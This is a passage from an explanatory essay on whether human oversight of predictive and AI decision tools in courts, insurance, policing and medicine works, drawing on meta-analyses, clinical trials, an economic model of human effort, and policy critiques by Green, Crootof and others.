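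A system's formal role is a poor guide to its influence. Judges in Kentucky and Dane County could all reject the recommendations they received, but the recommendations changed bail a great deal in Kentucky and only slightly in Dane County. A naviHealth physician could ignore the length-of-stay estimate altogether, while a Spanish officer can't ignore a low rating he thinks is too high. Yet naviHealth's case managers were the ones who feared for their jobs if they departed from the system.

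The cases also differ in which errors the institution learns about, and institutions seem to guard against those errors. Judges facing a competitive election detained more people, and naviHealth set targets for days of care. Both have other explanations, such as the insurer's interest in saving money. But an institution that corrects only one kind of error will tend to make more of the other.

Most of these seven cases are well known because something went wrong or because an agency gave researchers access, so they can't show how often predictive systems fail. They are more useful for working out why similar arrangements had different results.

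### Do people and AI decide better together?

Each institution in the table except Uber combined a system with a person, usually in the hope that the two would do better together than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had tested this, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

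The comparison of results from different tasks uses Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
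| The better of the two, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, when choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, when creating something | +0.19 (not significant) |

AI usually improved people's performance, but on average the two together did worse than the better one alone. The combination beat both only where people alone were better than the AI.

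One experiment in the review shows how this happens. It used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. By the review formula in the first section, people had to be 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one to improve on this AI. They did so with birds but not with hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

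This complicates most of the seven cases, because institutions usually buy a tool believing that it forecasts better than their staff. If they are right, adding a person will tend to make the forecasts worse than the tool's own. But when the law requires a person to decide, as at a bail hearing, the relevant comparison is with people working alone, and by that comparison the AI usually helped.

The averages are a weak basis for predicting what will happen in any particular office. The results varied widely, the participants included students and online workers as well as doctors, and the researchers chose the tasks. The comparison with the better of the two also uses a slightly inflated standard, because picking the higher of two noisy results afterward tends to overstate performance.

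Newer AI doesn't seem to have changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, which produces text or images. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53). In the 171 results where researchers also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35).

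AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this second analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong. The analysis also left out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, which most of the seven institutions use. It is therefore better evidence about a doctor using a chatbot than about a judge using a points score.

The 2024 review found that explaining the AI's answer to people made no significant difference, but the 2026 analysis found that people improved more when they received an explanation. The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, an arrangement the earlier review had found in only three experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, since the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

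### When a language model is wrong

An average improvement can hide the cases in which advice does harm. Researchers have looked for these cases in several recent trials by studying physicians who received wrong answers from language models.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). All had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious errors inserted. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

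The comparison group received good advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap may come from ChatGPT raising that group's scores. The trial therefore can't show how much the errors lowered physicians' scores compared with working alone. It does suggest that neither a course on AI nor the freedom to ignore the chatbot is enough protection against its errors.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, reports a trial of a possible remedy. The trial gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

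The result is promising, but errors that researchers insert may be easier for other models to detect than errors that language models make naturally. If all the models have learned the same mistake from similar data, the light will be green despite the error. The physicians also received both cues together, so the benefit may have come from only one of them.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied natural errors. They built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites medical sources. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether the citations supported the answer, and could change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

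The effect of CORA's advice depended heavily on whether a citation seemed to back it up.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Citations are supposed to let people check an answer. In this study, they seem to have done that when they were visibly irrelevant, but to have made things worse when they looked relevant and the answer was wrong. The citations weren't assigned at random, so the study doesn't prove that they caused this. A plausible wrong answer may both mislead a physician and make its citations look supportive. The numbers in the bottom row are also small.

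CORA's own accuracy fits the pattern in the meta-analyses. Chanda and colleagues' figures for 192 of the questions imply that it answered 87.5% of them correctly. The physicians scored lower with its help, although their score covers a larger set of questions.

Results from pathology look much more reassuring, but mainly because the AI was seldom wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomized trial of an AI system that is not a language model. Wrong AI advice led pathologists into an error in only 12 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. If the 12 were among those, wrong advice did harm about one time in ten, so a hospital that bought a worse system could not count on the same low total.

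Language models may also mislead people more than a numerical score does, because their text is fluent and sounds confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### How a better AI can lead to worse decisions

In the trials, researchers gave people a case and observed what they did with the advice. In an office, people also decide how hard to work on a case, and they may try less if they know a machine will provide an answer. To study this, Athey and colleagues added an AI to Aghion and Tirole's model of authority.

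An organization wants someone to choose the best of several options, and a human and an AI can both look for it. The AI finds the answer with probability *E*, at no extra cost. The human finds it with probability *e*, which rises with effort, and effort is unpleasant. The human also has slightly different preferences from the organization. Two numbers describe how different:

- α (alpha) is the share of its best possible payoff that the organization gets when the human's favourite option goes ahead.
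- β (beta) is the share of their best possible payoff that the human gets when the organization's favourite goes ahead.

Suppose the human and the organization each get a payoff of 1 from their own favourite option and 0.8 from the other's. If both got 1 from the other's favourite too, they would want the same thing. Effort *e* costs the human *e*²/2. Without an AI, the human does best by raising *e* to 1, so the human always finds the options and picks their own favourite, which gives the organization 0.80.

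Now add an AI that finds the answer 60% of the time, and let it decide whenever it does. The human's work matters only in the other 40% of cases, so it pays to reduce effort from 1 to 0.4. The organization gets 1 in 60% of cases. It gets 0.8 in the 16% where the AI fails and the human succeeds (40% of 40%), and nothing in the remaining 24%. In total:

0.60 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.8 = 0.728

The organization is worse off after adding a free and quite capable AI. If the human had kept working as hard as before, it would have got 0.92.

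Letting the human decide keeps effort higher, at 0.52, because the human's own findings now always count. But the human still has the AI to fall back on. The organization gets 0.8 in the 52% of cases where the human succeeds, and 1 in the 28.8% of cases (48% × 60%) where the human fails and the AI succeeds. On average it gets 0.704, slightly less than when the AI decides.

| AI finds the answer | Human effort if the AI decides | Organization's payoff | Human effort if the human decides | Organization's payoff |
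|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.87 |

For the organization to do as well as it did at the start, the AI has to find the answer 75% of the time if it makes the decision, and 80% of the time if the human does. Whoever decides, a better AI always reduces the human's effort, and giving the AI the decision reduces it further. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organization may sometimes do best with a less reliable AI than it could have. It may even prefer one biased against the human's interests, so that the human works harder to avoid relying on it.

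In this model, the human does the work before learning what the AI found. Allegheny's call screeners likewise assess a report before running the tool. That order keeps the score from influencing their first impression, but in the model people still put in less effort because they know help is coming.

The exact figures depend on assumptions that favor the human, including that a person working alone never fails. The model also leaves out what people do with the effort they save. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the time saved is valuable to a health service short of radiologists.

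Two other omissions matter more for decisions about people. First, the AI in the basic model gives no answer when it fails to find the right one, whereas real systems produce a score for everyone and are sometimes wrong with high confidence. (An extension lets the AI pick a worse option.) Second, the model includes no payoff for the people affected. It identifies the arrangement that is best for the organization, and a defendant or patient could lose under that arrangement. For an insurer, for example, the best choice might be to end payment early.

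Evidence that real staff make less effort when they have a predictive tool is mixed. In the Nottingham pilot study, readers looked slightly less closely at images in which the AI had missed a cancer. In Allegheny County, running the tool may have led staff to read the records more carefully. The model of staff effort is best treated as a reason to measure effort before and after a tool is introduced, which hardly any institution does.

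### How scores influence people

Reduced effort is one way a system gains real authority. The seven cases show five others, which call for different remedies.

Anchoring changes what people believe. A person who sees a number first tends to form a judgement close to it, as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment apparently did. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision before showing them the advice improved the result. He also describes simulated bail and sentencing decisions in which people who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to everything else. A judge could therefore reject a tool's recommendation and still be influenced by it, because seeing the score led the judge to give risk more weight.

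Liability and targets influence people's decisions even when their beliefs don't change, as seems to have happened with Kentucky's judges and naviHealth's case managers. Training them to distrust the computer would achieve little. The institution would instead have to change what happens to people who depart from the system.

People can't disagree intelligently with a system when they lack the information to check its output. The Dutch official received a flagged claim without the reason for the flag, and so had nothing specific to check. More information could help in this case, unlike at naviHealth. But it has to be provided carefully, because in the study of CORA, physicians did worse when an irrelevant or misread source made a wrong answer look well founded.

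A system can also determine which cases a person reviews, as in hiring, or how many people review each one, as in the Swedish screening trial. Reviewers can't correct for this selection, however careful they are. The institution has to examine a random sample of the cases the system set aside, or follow them up as the Swedish researchers did.

Several of these routes can lead staff to accept a system's output, so a high acceptance rate, as with the Spanish police ratings, doesn't show which one did. An institution could find out by asking some staff, in confidence and with no effect on the case, what they would have decided if nobody could blame them. Answers that match the official decisions would suggest anchoring or honest agreement, while answers that differ would suggest liability or targets.

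### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash and absorbs force that would otherwise reach the passengers. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs blame in the same way for an organization or a technology. When an automated system fails, blame falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it, and this protects the people who designed and bought it.

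Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the officers for a poor investigation. The chief said on television that facial recognition had not failed, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such an unreliable tool into use.

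That argument doesn't excuse the officers, who made their own mistake by arresting a man without checking a match from a system that is nearly always wrong. The idea of a crumple zone is most useful for showing that disciplining the two officers leaves the department with the same tool.

Blame of this kind is surprisingly hard to find in the seven cases, where governments and a company had to answer for the systems, rather than front-line staff. The naviHealth therapist who lost her job said the company had fired her for missing its targets, not for a wrong decision about a patient. Staff discipline seldom becomes public, so the record may be misleading. Still, the people in the loop more often protected others without being blamed themselves, because their involvement served as a reason not to examine the system. UnitedHealth pointed to its physicians and SCHUFA to its customers, and the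 Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the judge's word that COMPAS had not changed the sentence.

### Green's case against human oversight

Many laws encourage this by treating a human decision-maker as the main safeguard. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them by what they call for. Twenty-three were passed or proposed laws, eight were guidance, and ten concerned US criminal risk assessments or Allegheny's screening tool.

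| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A token human is enough to avoid the rule |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | People often use their discretion badly |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it, and its usual ingredients seldom improve decisions |

He first concludes that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. London police, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges often override risk assessments, but usually to detain people the tool would have released, and more often when the defendant is Black.

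His second conclusion is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a bad tool look safe and lets an agency adopt it with less scrutiny. Officials can then praise the algorithm as better than people and, when someone complains, reply that a person checks it. Green found, for example, that the Austrian employment service promoted its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but defended it as a mere "second opinion".

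He finds the same contradiction in *Loomis*, which allowed judges to use a risk score as long as it didn't determine the sentence. A score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

Green is persuasive about the policies, but he overstates the evidence on people. He treats Allegheny, where staff caught many miscalculated scores, as an exception. Later evidence includes more successes, including the trials in Larimer County and Sweden, and the meta-analyses found that people usually do better with AI than without it. This suggests that oversight works in some arrangements and not in others. That is still enough to support Green's main point, because a law that simply requires human oversight doesn't distinguish between the arrangements that work and those that don't.

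### Four remedies

Critics of the present rules mostly agree that adding a person is not enough, but they disagree about what an institution should do before it knows whether a tool will improve its decisions.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to write a report showing that an algorithm is suitable for the decision before using it. Green would forbid some uses outright. For the rest, suitability would depend on how much the decision needs individual discretion and how well the algorithm has done in rigorous, open tests.

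| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People only |
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would have to test the combination, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the tool went into use. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

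This sets a higher standard for algorithms than for the people they would replace. No caseworker had to prove in a laboratory that her unaided judgement protects children. And while an agency gathers evidence on a helpful tool, families still suffer from the mistakes of the existing system. Green replies that an agency can reject a tool and still reform in other ways. A better reply is that a randomized trial could itself provide the justification. An agency could use the tool in half of its cases for a year, as Dane County did, and those cases would get whatever benefit the tool offered.

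Public approval is a weaker safeguard than testing. Dutch politicians were demanding tougher action on fraud when the tax authority introduced its model, and they might well have approved it. But a published report would at least have given outsiders a chance to object to the nationality indicator.

**Regulation should cover the person and the machine together.** In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they insert a person to make up for an algorithm's weakness, as if the strengths of the two would simply add up. People and machines affect each other, and combining them creates new problems, such as the lost effort in Athey, Bryan and Gans's model.

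Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify why a person is involved in an automated decision. That person might be there to correct errors, justify the decision, treat someone with dignity, slow things down or take responsibility. These jobs require different conditions. An official who must catch errors needs time and independent information, and a regulator can judge her by how many she catches. An official whose job is to listen to a benefit claimant could do it well without improving accuracy. Crootof and colleagues cite the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as examples of rules that cover the equipment, the people and the organization together.

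A train crash is obvious, though, and investigators can work back from it to the signal, the driver and the shift pattern. When a welfare office wrongly refuses a claim, often nothing happens that anyone would investigate. Regulators who rely on accidents to reveal problems will learn slowly in a field where most accidents are invisible. They could produce some of the missing evidence by requiring independent review of randomly chosen decisions, or by adding test cases with known errors to a caseworker's queue. They could also limit caseloads and ban targets tied to a prediction, both of which are easy to check. At naviHealth, such a ban would have dealt directly with the 1% target, which a requirement for a physician's signature did not.

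This approach doesn't settle whether an agency should use a tool at all. The three lawyers say they disagree with one another about that.

Angelina Wang and colleagues argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that some predictive decisions about individuals are illegitimate, and that better engineering can't fix the usual faults. For example, the recorded outcome is often a poor substitute for what matters, and a forecast of trouble doesn't show which action would prevent it. Both problems appeared in Allegheny County, where the system used removal from home as a proxy for harm. Green partly agrees. He points out that greater accuracy would not satisfy critics who think police facial recognition violates basic rights, and might make them angrier. Several US jurisdictions have banned police use of facial recognition.

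But refusing a tool doesn't remove the need to predict. A judge without a score still has to guess who will come back to court, and keeping the guess private doesn't make it more accurate. Those who favour refusal can answer that the institution should sometimes drop the decision too. A court could release everyone charged with a minor offence and send them all a reminder of the date. The Dutch tax authority could have asked every parent for the missing signature before paying, instead of predicting who would forget it. This works where an institution can treat everyone alike, but police in Madrid have one protection officer for every 100 women and must decide whom to protect first.

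Jon Kleinberg, Cass Sunstein and others conclude from the record of human judgement that better algorithms should have more authority. If an algorithm forecasts better than people, and people make its results worse when they interfere, as most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did, then keeping people in charge leads to needless deaths or loss of liberty. An algorithm also treats identical files identically. An auditor can test it, but not a judge, by changing one fact in a file, such as the defendant's neighbourhood, and running it again to see whether the result changes.

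Researchers judge whether an algorithm is "better" by comparing its predictions with a recorded outcome, usually the one it was built to predict. As the Dutch case showed, a model can get better at predicting that outcome and do more harm. Its mistakes are also consistent, whereas ten biased managers would at least be biased in different ways.

Supporters can reply that people have the same problem and that it is harder to see in them. Caseworkers also learn from removals and complaints and carry over old prejudices, but no one can inspect how they weigh evidence or adjust the level of risk at which they act. Once an institution finds that its algorithm is predicting the wrong outcome, it can correct every future decision at once. This is a good reply where the true outcome eventually becomes known, as it mostly does with cancer. Where it doesn't, nobody can tell whether the algorithm is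 better than the people it would replace, and a change meant to correct every decision could just as easily make them all wrong in the same way.
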